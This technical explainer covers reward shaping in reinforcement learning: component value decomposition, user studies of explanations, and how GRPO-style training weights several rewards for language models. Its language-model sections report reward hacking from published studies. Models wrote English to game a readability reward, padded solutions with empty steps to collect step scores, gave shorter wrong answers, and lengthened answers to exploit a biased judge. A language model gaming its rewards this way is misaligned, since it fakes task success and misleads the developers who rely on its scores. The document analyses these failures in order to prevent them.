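### Shaping that favours the same actions as the task

Suppose the corridor robot gains 20 points for each step towards the dock and loses 20 for each step away. With γ at 0.9 and the robot two squares from the dock, this bonus favours stepping towards the dock by 9.2 points. The dock reward and the effort penalty together favour the same step by 3.25 points. The bonus would still decide the action if those two terms favoured stepping away by the same amount. Since they favour the same step as the bonus, the robot loses nothing by following it.

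That agreement may not hold outside the conditions of training. If a wall blocks the corridor and the only way round it starts behind the robot, the bonus counts against the first steps of the detour because they lead away from the dock. A robot that learned mainly from the bonus may push against the wall. A trainer should look for situations in which shaping and the task favour different actions, especially those the agent will meet in use. An exact potential-based term can't cause this conflict, because it changes the long-term value of every action in a given state by the same amount.

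### A penalty that works without showing up

A whole policy can depend on a reward term that makes no difference to any single choice the agent faces. Suppose a robot stands two squares from a pit with a coin at the bottom. It loses 1 point for each move, loses nothing for waiting and gains 5 points for the coin. Falling in loses it 100 points and ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted. The trained robot waits where it is.

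If the robot took one step towards the pit, it would then wait at the edge under its current policy. A reward difference explanation would show a 1-point loss for effort and no difference for the coin or the fall. Yet the fall penalty is the only reason the robot stays out of the pit. If the trainer removed it and retrained the robot, the robot would make both moves, losing 2 points for effort and gaining 5 for the coin.

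The formula for a component difference shows why this happens. For a term c and two actions that lead to states s₁′ and s₂′,

Δ_c = (difference in immediate reward) + γ[V_c(s₁′) − V_c(s₂′)]

where V_c is the value of term c if the agent follows its present policy from that state. If neither action causes a fall at once, and the policy avoids a fall from both next states, the difference for the fall penalty is zero. The better the agent is at correcting mistakes, the less the penalty shows up.

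In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) forced an agent driving a simulated car on a highway to take its second-best action once. They then let it drive on and showed the next seven states beside those of the original run. When they picked states by the gap between action values, the agents returned to their original path so readily that the two runs looked almost identical. They note that recovery is harder in some environments and suggest forcing several actions in a row instead of one.

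So a small crash difference near the ground is weak evidence that a lander ignores crashes.

### Wrong predictions can still decide an action

MacGlashan and colleagues caution that value estimates are an agent's beliefs, not ground truth. Because the agent acts on these estimates, even inaccurate ones can show which reward term dominates a choice, but they don't reliably show whether that choice does harm. For example, if an agent wrongly predicts that it will lose 30 points by firing its engine, that prediction still helps determine what it does, but is no evidence that it would lose those points.

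*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that chose what to attack in a simple strategy game, with separate values for damage to enemies, friendly forts and towns. The values predicted large penalties for damage to friends, often even when the agent was attacking an enemy. Yet the final policy appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no other option. The agent had learned with SARSA, so its values still included penalties from random attacks that it made only during training.

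Of the study's 124 participants, only 8 pointed out the fault. All 8 had seen reward bars, which are charts of the component values. The fault was visible in these charts, but most participants who saw them missed it.

### Two terms at a peak always share influence equally

Influence, the gradient measure for continuous actions, has a limitation when used to compare shaping with the task. At a peak inside the allowed range of actions, the terms' slopes cancel, so if only two terms vary with the action, each gets exactly half the influence, whatever its weight.

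In the earlier example, the two terms had the values −(a − 1)² and −9a², where a is the action. The table extends this example by giving the first term a weight w. The peak of the total reward moves to a = w/(w + 9), but the two terms' shares stay equal.

| w | Chosen action | Influence of each term | Shift if the first term is removed | Shift if the second term is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
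| 1 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 81 | 0.9 | 50% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The last two columns show a large change in which term matters more, but no change in influence. Grouping a reward into "shaping" and "everything else" creates this two-term case. At a peak, a 50% share for shaping then follows from arithmetic and gives no information about the agent, so it is safer to measure how far the best action moves when the shaping is removed.

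### Four tests, from cheapest to most expensive

The easiest test is to score the finished policy on the task measure alone. For a lander, the trainer could record the share of runs that end at rest on the pad, along with the fuel used if fuel matters. The number of runs limits what the trainer can conclude. An agent that crashes 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 landings without a crash, so 300 safe landings suggest that the true crash rate is below about 1%.

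The score also needs a comparison, such as the simulator's hand-written pilot or an agent trained on another reward, because a 90% success rate may be excellent on one task and poor on another. Metrics that compare reward functions, such as the one in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), can help a designer choose a reward, but they don't replace a score for the trained policy. If the policy matches the best known alternative under realistic conditions, the trainer has no evidence that the shaping does harm, even if it dominates the reward.

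The next test looks for states in which another action has a higher task value than the one the agent chooses. If a* is the agent's choice, the task value it gives up in state s is

G(s) = maxₐ Q_task(s, a) − Q_task(s, a*)

The numbers below are invented.

| State | Agent's action | Task value | Best action for the task | Task value | Given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High above the pad | Main engine | 5.0 | Do nothing | 5.1 | 0.1 |
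| Low and upright | Do nothing | 88.0 | Main engine | 88.5 | 0.5 |
| Low and tilting | Main engine | 52.0 | Left engine | 70.0 | 18.0 |

The first two gaps are too small to trust. Even after MacGlashan and colleagues improved their lander's inputs, its predictions of the landing bonus were typically off by about 1 point near the end of an episode. The third gap deserves attention. A landing is worth 200 points more than a crash, so before discounting, 18 points correspond to a 9-percentage-point difference in the chance of landing. To check whether the gap is real, the trainer can restore that state in the simulator and force each action over many runs. How often the agent gets into such a state also matters.

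If the task values are exact and the gap is zero in every possible state, no policy can earn more task reward. If the gap is positive in some state, the policy improvement theorem implies that switching to the better action there would increase the task reward from that state. But shaping may not have caused the loss, since a fuel penalty or incomplete training could also produce a positive gap. The trainer can check whether leaving the shaping out of the sum changes the agent's choice.

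A list of visited states can also miss harm, because the better action may appear only in a state the agent never enters, just as the fall penalty made a difference only at the edge of the pit. As a partial remedy, a trainer could adapt the method that Amitai and colleagues eventually used to choose states. They compared the values of the states that the original and altered runs had reached after several steps. The trainer could force several actions in a row, then make the same comparison using the task value alone.

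A test that takes more compute is to continue training one copy of the agent while gradually lowering the shaping weight to zero. A second copy should train for just as long with the shaping unchanged, since extra training alone may improve the agent. If the first copy does better on the task measure, the shaping was probably limiting its performance.

The other outcomes are harder to interpret. If the score stays the same, shaping may be harmless by that stage, or the agent may no longer explore enough to find a better policy. If the score falls, the shaping may have expressed part of the task. For example, a lander without its distance term has no direct incentive to land on the pad. Alternatively, the task reward may be too rare or delayed to keep the policy stable without shaping.

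The test that takes the most computing time is to retrain from scratch without the term, using several random seeds. At the 142 steps per second that MacGlashan and colleagues measured for SAC-D on a walking course, a million training steps take about two hours. Testing each of the lander's nine terms this way, with ten runs of that length per term, would take about 176 hours.

Retraining without the term shows its effect on the whole policy, but it removes the term's guidance along with any distortion. If the new agent never learns the task, the result shows only that it needed guidance early in training. The trainer can then replace the term with an exact potential-based version, or another source of guidance, and compare two agents that have both learned the task.

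### Why new weights on old values don't predict the retrained policy

Setting a term's weight to zero in the component values, without retraining, can give the wrong best action. In the pit example, with the fall penalty at zero, the old values still put waiting at 0 and a step towards the pit at −1, because they were calculated for a policy that stops at the edge. The recalculation therefore predicts that the robot will wait, but the retrained robot jumps in.

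Retraining also changes what the robot does later in the task. At the edge, jumping in is now worth 5 − 1 = 4 points, so the robot's choice there changes. That raises the value of the first step from −1 to −1 + 4 = 3, which changes the choice at the starting square too. A single recalculation makes only the first of these corrections, and a longer task may need many more.

For new weights v, the recalculated value describes the old policy π, while ideal retraining finds the best policy:

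max over all policies π′ of Σᵢ vᵢQᵢ^π′(s, a) ≥ Σᵢ vᵢQᵢ^π(s, a)

If the component values are accurate, retraining could therefore achieve at least the recalculated value. In the example, the recalculated value is 0 and the retrained robot earns 3. The calculation helps find terms to investigate, but it isn't enough to establish that removing a term would be safe.

### Is decomposition the only way to see dominance?

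Retraining an agent without a shaping term can reveal that term's effect on the policy. A trainer with a simulator can also force each action, let the agent continue, and record the return from every reward term, without training separate value outputs. In 2019 Juozapaitis and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, their method was "the only way to make such observations". Given these alternatives, that claim is too strong if it means that no other method can show whether shaping controls an agent.

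However, forced runs measure what the agent would actually earn, not what it predicted when it chose, so they could fail to show why it made a choice based on a false prediction. Separate values show how much each named term contributed to the agent's estimate, and the 2019 claim is most convincing here.

A single value can also be split by when the rewards arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone choosing between two routes. One has four coins worth 1 point each, and the other has a treasure chest worth 4 points at the end. With γ at 0.95, the coin route has a value of 3.52 and the chest route has a value of 3.26. These totals don't show that the coin route gives a little reward at every step while the chest route gives it all at once.

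One method predicts the reward at each of the next N steps and has one more output for all later reward. In Lunar Lander, it could separate the landing bonus at the end from the shaping rewards during the descent, but not the distance reward from the speed reward when both arrive on the same step.

Knowing which term decides an action also isn't enough to know how to change it. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which is not Saulières's survey of the same name, Milani, Topin and colleagues suggest combining reward decomposition with methods that trace a value estimate to particular training experiences. A trainer could then see which experiences produced a suspicious prediction.

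### Whether people read the agent's priorities correctly

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) ran two user studies, one with a driving agent and one with an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. They recruited 164 people for each study and kept 127 and 159 respectively after screening. For each pair of reward terms, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that the agent was indifferent.

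Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. Half the groups saw short videos, and the others saw still images with reward bars. Within each half, one group saw states the agent met often, and the other saw "important" states, where the choice of action made a large difference to the predicted total. Participants saw eight states per agent in the driving study and five in the Pac-Man study.

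In both studies, the groups with reward bars identified the agents' priorities significantly better than those with videos. Showing states selected for their importance helped the video group in Pac-Man but not in driving. When two priorities were close, even people who saw the bars often answered incorrectly. The table gives the share of correct answers for two such agents. The driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and the Pac-Man agent valued eating ghosts only slightly above eating ordinary pills.

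| What participants saw | Driving agent | Pac-Man agent |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of frequent states | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Videos of important states | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Images of frequent states with bars | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Images of important states with bars | 0.55 | 0.31 |

Random guessing among three answers would give about 0.33, so by this comparison none of the Pac-Man groups beat chance. The driving result was better, but nearly half the answers were wrong even with the best explanation.

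The Pac-Man study also shows why a reward's weights are a poor guide to an agent's priorities. One agent earned 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost, yet it focused on ordinary pills because the maze contained so many of them. The researchers therefore worked out each agent's true priorities from its actions and component values. This favoured the groups that saw the bars, since the bars came from the same values that helped define the correct answers. In the published version, Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been particularly suited to reward decomposition.

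A more serious problem is that the agents used the hybrid reward architecture, which calculates each term's value as if the agent will pursue that term alone. The bars may therefore not describe the policy the agent follows. Septon and colleagues checked that the driving agent earned about as much reward as one without separate values, but that doesn't show that each bar was accurate. Participants could have read a bar correctly and still been misled about the agent.

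Amitai and colleagues tested whether showing the consequences of an action would help, using three of the same driving reward settings in two further studies with 115 and 49 participants after exclusions. With reward bars alone, participants answered correctly 45% and 48% of the time. With only a video of what would have happened after the second-best action, they answered correctly 42% and 40% of the time. Showing both raised this to 64% and 63%, but 26 of the 49 people who tried all three explanations ranked the combination last.

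People's confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have understood an agent. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing. They tested four kinds of explanation, none of which split the reward by term. People shown videos of similar moments from training answered correctly 53% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and no other kind of explanation clearly beat guessing across all the goals. People shown maps of the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's action were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, but 24% of those answers were correct.

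Participants in all these studies had to identify an agent's priorities or goal, but they did not have to judge whether a shaping term had made the agent worse at its task. Most were not specialists. A team could test its own reviewers by asking them to predict, from the component values, what the agent will do when the shaping weight falls to zero, and then running the experiment.

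## Language models trained on several rewards at once

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on a sum of rewards. The model receives a prompt, writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually gets its reward only when the answer is complete. In mathematics, the task reward might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the shaping terms that developers add for length, format, style, readability and progress through a solution. It finds that developers typically combine competing aims in a sum with fixed weights, and warns that each added term gives the model something new to exploit.

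Nearly all of this training uses a discount factor of 1, so unlike in Lunar Lander, a shaping term gains no advantage by arriving earlier than the task reward. A small shaping term can still outweigh the task reward, because a widely used training method rescales the rewards before using them.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, has no network that estimates values, so it offers no component values to inspect. Instead, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, often between 4 and 16. GRPO adds up the rewards for each answer and compares the total with the others in the group:

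advantage = (answer's total − mean total of the group) / standard deviation of the group's totals

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantages further from zero have a stronger effect.

Suppose a model writes four answers to a hard problem and all four are wrong. A correct answer would have earned 1 point. A bonus for brevity pays 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, with the most for the shortest answer. The mean is 0.015 and the standard deviation is about 0.0112, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The bonus is worth at most 3% of a correct answer, yet it decides the whole update, which teaches the model to write shorter wrong answers. A bonus ten times smaller would give the same advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. With no bonus at all, every advantage would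 be zero and the prompt would teach the model nothing. (Software that calculates the standard deviation by dividing by three instead of four gives ±1.16 and ±0.39.)

If the longest answer is correct, the totals are 1, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the advantages are 1.73, −0.60, −0.58 and −0.55. The bonus now has little effect on the advantages. Its influence therefore depends on how often all the answers in a group tie on correctness. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being right, this happens 66% of the time in groups of four and 19% of the time in groups of sixteen. The figures are the same for a 90% chance, so easy prompts produce as many ties as hard ones.

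A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. In the all-wrong group, its advantages range only from −0.015 to 0.015, in proportion to the bonus.

### Rewards with a larger spread dominate

A term can also dominate when the answers differ on every reward. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculated how closely GRPO's advantage follows each reward. For a very large group, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

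(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this reduces to σᵢ/σ. Two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so the second almost completely determines the update. The average size of a reward makes no difference. A term that pays 10 points to every answer disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean, just as an alive bonus drops out of a choice between two safe actions.

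Spread is a poor guide to importance, partly because it includes noise. Ichihara and colleagues tested this with 50 possible actions, each with a fixed true value. They used three noisy measurements of that value as rewards, with noise standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and subtracted a tenth of the noisiest reward from the second. All three rewards were still higher on average for the same actions. Even so, GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, although the least noisy one was the most reliable guide to the best action.

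Their remedy, MO-GRPO, divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before adding them. They tested the methods on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. A separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the translations with those of the untrained model. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate against the untrained model |
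|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The model trained with GRPO raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words and eventually by writing in English. One English sentence scored 0.99 for readability. The model trained with Dr. GRPO had the same problem, but less severely. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This rescales every advantage in a group by the same factor, so it doesn't change the relative influence of the rewards.

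Before training, the Llama model failed to write Chinese in 14.7% of its translations into Chinese. GRPO raised this rate to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for writing in another language, the rate fell to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, and their win rates were 71.5% and 74.0%. This repair to the faulty readability reward therefore removed most of the difference between the methods.

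Equal scaling can also leave a model with little to learn. In a test on following instructions, one reward came from a model that tends to prefer long answers, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, which Ichihara and colleagues regard as the right outcome when both rewards matter. This outcome is likely whenever two rewards conflict strongly, because each reward's correlation with the combined advantage is √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. When ρ is −0.8, each reward's correlation with the combined advantage is only 0.32.

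### Scaling each reward separately, then weighting it

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also scales each reward separately, but does so to preserve the difference between partial and full success. Suppose a prompt has two answers, each scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, and one answer fails both. GRPO adds the rewards before scaling them, so it gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other answer passes one or both. GDPO scales each reward within the group first, then multiplies it by a weight and adds the results. With both weights set to 1, the advantages are ±0.71 for one pass and ±1.41 for two. GDPO then rescales the advantages across all the prompts in the batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

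In a test on calling software tools, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward was either 0 or 1. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted answers, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO led by 1.7 percentage points on accuracy and 0.6 on format.

Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Accuracy was 29.3%, but none of the answers had the right format, compared with 4.7% before training. They attribute this to unstable training. Another possible cause is the loss of the division's effect on the format reward. When answers tie on correctness and differ only in format, the division scales the format difference up to about the size a correctness difference would have. Without it, the format difference stays small beside correctness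 gaps of up to 6 points. The amplification that lets a brevity bonus dominate may therefore also help a model learn a useful habit from a small reward.

Separate scaling also enlarges small terms in every group, including groups where the answers differ on correctness. This side effect is serious because it discards the designer's choice of how much each term matters, such as 0.03 for a bonus and 1 for a correct answer. The table uses the earlier group in which only the longest answer is correct. It omits GDPO's last step, which would not change the order of the answers.

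| Answer | Correctness | Brevity bonus | GRPO advantage | Separate scaling, equal weights | Separate scaling, bonus weighted 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest | 1 | 0 | 1.73 | 0.39 | 1.60 |
| Second longest | 0 | 0.01 | −0.60 | −1.02 | −0.62 |
| Second shortest | 0 | 0.02 | −0.58 | −0.13 | −0.53 |
| Shortest | 0 | 0.03 | −0.55 | 0.76 | −0.44 |

With equal weights, the shortest wrong answer gets a higher advantage than the correct one. A weight of 0.1 on the bonus puts the correct answer back ahead. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can cause problems when some aims matter more than others, and leave weighted versions of MO-GRPO to future work. They also found that scaling by a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated before training, prevented the exploit almost as well as scaling within each group. However, these statistics differed between text datasets,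 so estimates from the wrong dataset could make training unstable.

GRPO applies the reward weights before dividing by the group's standard deviation, so when all responses in a group tie on correctness, the length term produces the same advantages at any weight above zero. GDPO applies the weights after the division, so a length term with a small weight still has a small effect on the update compared with other prompts.

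### Length rewards and short wrong answers

In practice, reward weights were less effective than this arithmetic suggests. Liu and colleagues trained reasoning models on mathematics, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more so under GDPO.

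Liu and colleagues tried to protect correctness in a 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight on the length reward. On the AIME mathematics competition, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points with either method. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit. GDPO's weights don't cancel in tied groups, so cancellation can't fully explain why the higher weights had so little effect. Liu and colleagues point out that staying short is much easier than solving the problem, so the model maximises the length reward first.

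Paying the length reward only for correct answers worked better. The table shows the results for the same model on AIME.

| Who earns the length reward | Method | Correct answers | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Short correct answers only | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
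| Short correct answers only | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The original length reward left the model less accurate than the starting model under both methods. With the condition added, GDPO improved on the starting model while still removing most of the overlong answers. The test has only 30 problems, so a gap of 3 points is about one problem. But changing the weight also had a more predictable effect with the condition. In the four-answer example, the condition would reduce every bonus to zero when all the answers are wrong.

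A per-token penalty can do more damage than a fixed length limit. Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, studied a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus λ times the number of tokens. If λ is 0.0005, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens scores −0.5, which is lower than the −0.25 for a wrong answer of 500 tokens. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO with λ fixed. For about 100 steps the answers grew shorter with little loss of accuracy, and then both length and accuracy collapsed.

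Their alternative raises λ, the weight on the length penalty, when the model's accuracy is above a reference level (62% in their experiment) and lowers it when accuracy is below. The penalty fell to zero by about step 100. Answers settled at 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, down from about 5,000, and accuracy on the test sets fell by less than 4 points.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compare several other forms of length control. One of them, RLOO-LP, gives

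reward = 0 for a wrong answer, and 1 − α × f(length) for a correct one

where f rises from 0 to 1 as an answer gets longer than the other correct answers to the same prompt. If α is below 1, every correct answer earns more than every wrong one, and length only ranks the correct answers.

Another method, ALP, penalizes the length of every answer but multiplies the penalty by the model's success rate on that prompt, so the penalty is weaker on hard problems. The multiplier never falls below 1 divided by the number of answers in the group. If the trainer then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the multiplier cancels when all the answers are wrong, and the penalty applies at full strength to the problems where it was meant to be weakest.

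A length penalty can also improve a model's performance on its task. Nohara and colleagues trained models with penalties of different strengths and often found the highest accuracy at an intermediate response length. On AIME 2024, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% with no penalty and responses of over 12,000 tokens. When responses were longest, the model's most common answer to a problem was correct more often, but its individual attempts also differed from that answer more often.

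Models can drift towards short answers even when no reward favours them. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) saw this in models that answer questions about images. They stopped the drift by penalising any wrong answer shorter than the shortest correct answer in its group. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised the score on one mathematics test from 41.9 to 44.5 but lowered it on another from 25.9 to 24.1. If every answer in a group is wrong, there is no correct answer to compare lengths with, and setting the penalty to zero keeps length from deciding the update.

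### Rewards for each step of a solution

A reward for the final answer doesn't show which steps of a solution were good, so developers can train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added these scores to the reward for a correct answer. They used PPO, which learns a value estimate, so the fault they found doesn't depend on GRPO's rescaling.

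The model learned to write many short steps that did not help solve the problem. In one sample, the later steps were single words or an emoji, and the total reward reached 146. In the main experiments, a correct answer was worth 5 points and each step up to 1, so six needless steps scored at 0.9 each would have earned more than a correct answer. On the MATH test set, the model solved 24.9% of problems before training and 30.6% after training with only the reward for correct answers. With the step scores added, it solved 11.2% after one pass through the training data.

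This is the same flaw as a bonus that an agent can collect again and again. Gao and colleagues offer two remedies. The first, Clip, replaces each step's score with

min(score − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. Good steps earn nothing and poor steps lose points, so padding can't raise the total. Used alone, though, Clip can favour leaving steps out, much as penalties can teach a robot to end an episode early.

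The second remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The exceptions are the second-to-last step, which keeps its full score, and the last step, which gets zero because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. For scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.1, −0.15, 0.95 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. Adding more steps would not change that sum. The cancellation resembles potential-based shaping, but the model chooses its first step, so that step's score can still affect what it writes.

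| Reward | MATH problems solved |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| With raw step scores, after one pass | 11.2% |
| With Clip | 30.3% |
| With Delta | 30.7% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The remedies removed the damage, but the step scores then added less than 1 point over rewarding correct answers alone. Across other models, the combination usually improved results further. Gao and colleagues also normalised the step scores to a standard scale, but this did not stop the model from exploiting them. Accuracy fell from 29.7% after two passes through the data to 12.4% after five.

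In later work, Yang and colleagues describe a method that values a step by the lowest score still to come instead of the sum. This greatly reduces the exploit because extra steps can't raise the minimum.

### A length reward that restrained a biased judge

Removing a length reward can raise a model's score but make the result less trustworthy. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained models to write practical instructions, such as how to glaze nuts in a slow cooker. A language model with 8 billion parameters judged the instructions, giving 1 point if it found no failure serious enough to keep the reader from reaching the goal. Its verdicts matched those of the majority of human raters on 80.5% of a test set.

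They added a reward for correctly numbered steps and another for length. The length reward gave 1 point to an answer within 20% of the length of a reference answer, and less the further the answer fell outside that range. They then used GRPO to train two models, one with the length reward and one without it.

| Model | Score before training | With length reward | Without length reward | Length without it, relative to the reference |
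|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3 | 43.5 | 54.4 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5 | 48.6 | 67.0 | 1.53 |

With the length reward, answers stayed within about 1% of the reference length on average, and the larger model scored 18 points lower than it did without that reward. Chang and colleagues had found in early experiments that rewriting instructions in more words could raise the score even when the rewrite was meant to add no information. They interpret the higher scores without the length reward as the result of longer answers.

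Their own figures support this. Across seven models without this training, each additional percentage point of length relative to the reference raised the odds of passing by about 1.5%, after controlling for topic and the numbers of steps and resources. Without the length reward, the larger model's answers grew by 53 percentage points. That would multiply the odds by 1.015^53, or about 2.2, and raise a score of 48.6 to about 68, close to the 67.0 the model actually reached. For the smaller model, the same calculation predicts about 56, and the actual score was 54.4.

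Some of the extra points may still reflect better answers, since longer instructions may include a cooking time or temperature that shorter ones leave out. Two other judges confirmed that the models trained with the length reward had improved, but people would need to compare both sets of answers to test the remaining 18 points. Here the shaping term may have kept the models from exploiting a fault in the task reward. Retraining without a term is therefore informative only if the trainer scores the result with a measure that the model has not learned to exploit.

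### What to log when there are no action values

GRPO offers no learned action value to split, but a trainer can split the advantage itself exactly. In each group, the part that comes from term i is

wᵢ × (answer's reward on term i − group mean of term i) / standard deviation of the totals

where wᵢ is the term's weight. These parts add up to the answer's advantage. To summarise a whole group, the trainer can calculate

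share of term i = covariance of the weighted term with the total / variance of the total

The shares add up to 100%. In the all-wrong group, the brevity bonus has a share of 100%. In the group whose longest answer is correct, its share is −2%, because it pushes slightly against the correct answer. An average over both groups would hide this difference, so the log should separate prompts whose answers are all wrong, all right, or a mix.

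The number of tied groups matters because, in GRPO, every group whose rewards vary has an average squared advantage of 1. If 66% of groups tie on correctness and the bonus varies within each of them, the bonus accounts for about two-thirds of the total squared advantage, however few points it adds.

The share is less useful for methods that scale each reward separately. If two terms have equal weights and both vary, each share is always exactly one half, just as it is for two terms when a trainer measures influence at a peak. A better warning sign for these methods is how often a wrong answer gets a higher advantage than a correct answer to the same prompt.

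A practical log would record, for each of the three kinds of prompt:

- the mean and standard deviation of every reward term within a group, before and after weighting;
- each term's share of the advantage;
- how often a wrong answer gets a higher advantage than a correct one;
- the length of correct and wrong answers, counted separately.

The means matter because a term can have no spread and still be necessary. Once every answer follows the required format, all answers receive the same format reward, so its share is zero. The model may still drop the format if the developer removes that reward and continues training, just as a robot that never falls may still depend on its fall penalty.

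## Training methods that protect the task reward

If tests show that a shaping term lowers an agent's task performance, the trainer can remove it or reduce its weight and train again. But the agent may need the term to start learning, and the right weight is hard to guess. Several training methods keep the shaping term but limit the harm it can do.

These methods aim for either policy invariance or policy improvement. Policy invariance means that the best policy is the same with the shaping rewards as without them. Policy improvement means that the agent's task return (its expected discounted total of task reward) is at least as high as that of a reference policy. Suppose the best possible policy has a task return of 100 and a policy trained only on shaping rewards reaches 70. Under policy invariance, a perfect learner would still reach 100, but a real one might stop at 10. Policy improvement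 with the shaping-only policy as the reference rules out returns below 70, but an agent that never exceeds 70 still satisfies it.

### Fading the shaping out

Policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES, uses shaping early in training and removes it before the end. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) introduced it for advice of unknown quality. The agent learns one value estimate, Q, from the task reward and another, Φ, from the advice. It then chooses the action with the highest

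Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a)

where ξ falls from 1 to 0 during training. The penalty schedules for walking robots run the other way and end at full weight. In PIES the advice never enters the task reward, so once ξ reaches zero the agent acts on its task values alone.

The schedule is the main weakness. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that an agent with a fixed schedule can waste training time on bad advice and spend too little on good advice.

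Fading a potential-based term also needs care. Bahrpeyma points out that multiplying the whole term by a changing weight breaks the guarantee. With γ at 1, suppose an agent moves from a score of 0 to a score of 10 while the weight is 1, then returns after the weight has dropped to 0.5. It gains 10 points and loses only 5, so the round trip pays. The weight has to go inside the score instead:

γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s)

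The round trip then adds up to zero. Changing the weight only between episodes also avoids the problem, as long as each episode ends with a score of zero.

### Making the agent repay its bonuses

Exploration bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. They shrink as the agent becomes familiar with a state, so they depend on the whole history of training, and the original potential theorem doesn't cover them. In 2024 Forbes and colleagues extended the theorem to include these bonuses and used the result to build two methods.

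Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) gives the agent its bonuses as usual, then subtracts their total on the last step of the episode, adjusted for discounting. If U is the discounted total of the bonuses and the last step is number N − 1, counting from zero, the agent loses U/γ^(N−1) on that step. Discounted to the start of the episode, this loss equals U, so the discounted sum of the bonuses and the loss is zero in every episode.

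In long episodes, the penalty needed to cancel a bonus becomes very large. With γ at 0.99, cancelling a 1-point bonus takes a penalty of 2.7 points if it comes 100 steps later, and about 23,000 points if it comes 1,000 steps later. A second version of PBIM subtracts the average bonus at every step, which leaves less to cancel at the end.

Generalized reward matching (GRM) can subtract each bonus earlier. With a delay of one step, the shaping reward is the current step's bonus minus the previous step's bonus divided by γ. This keeps the subtractions small, but it also leaves little incentive to seek unfamiliar states. An agent that finds equally unfamiliar states on every step earns 1 point on the first step and then loses about 0.01 on each later one.

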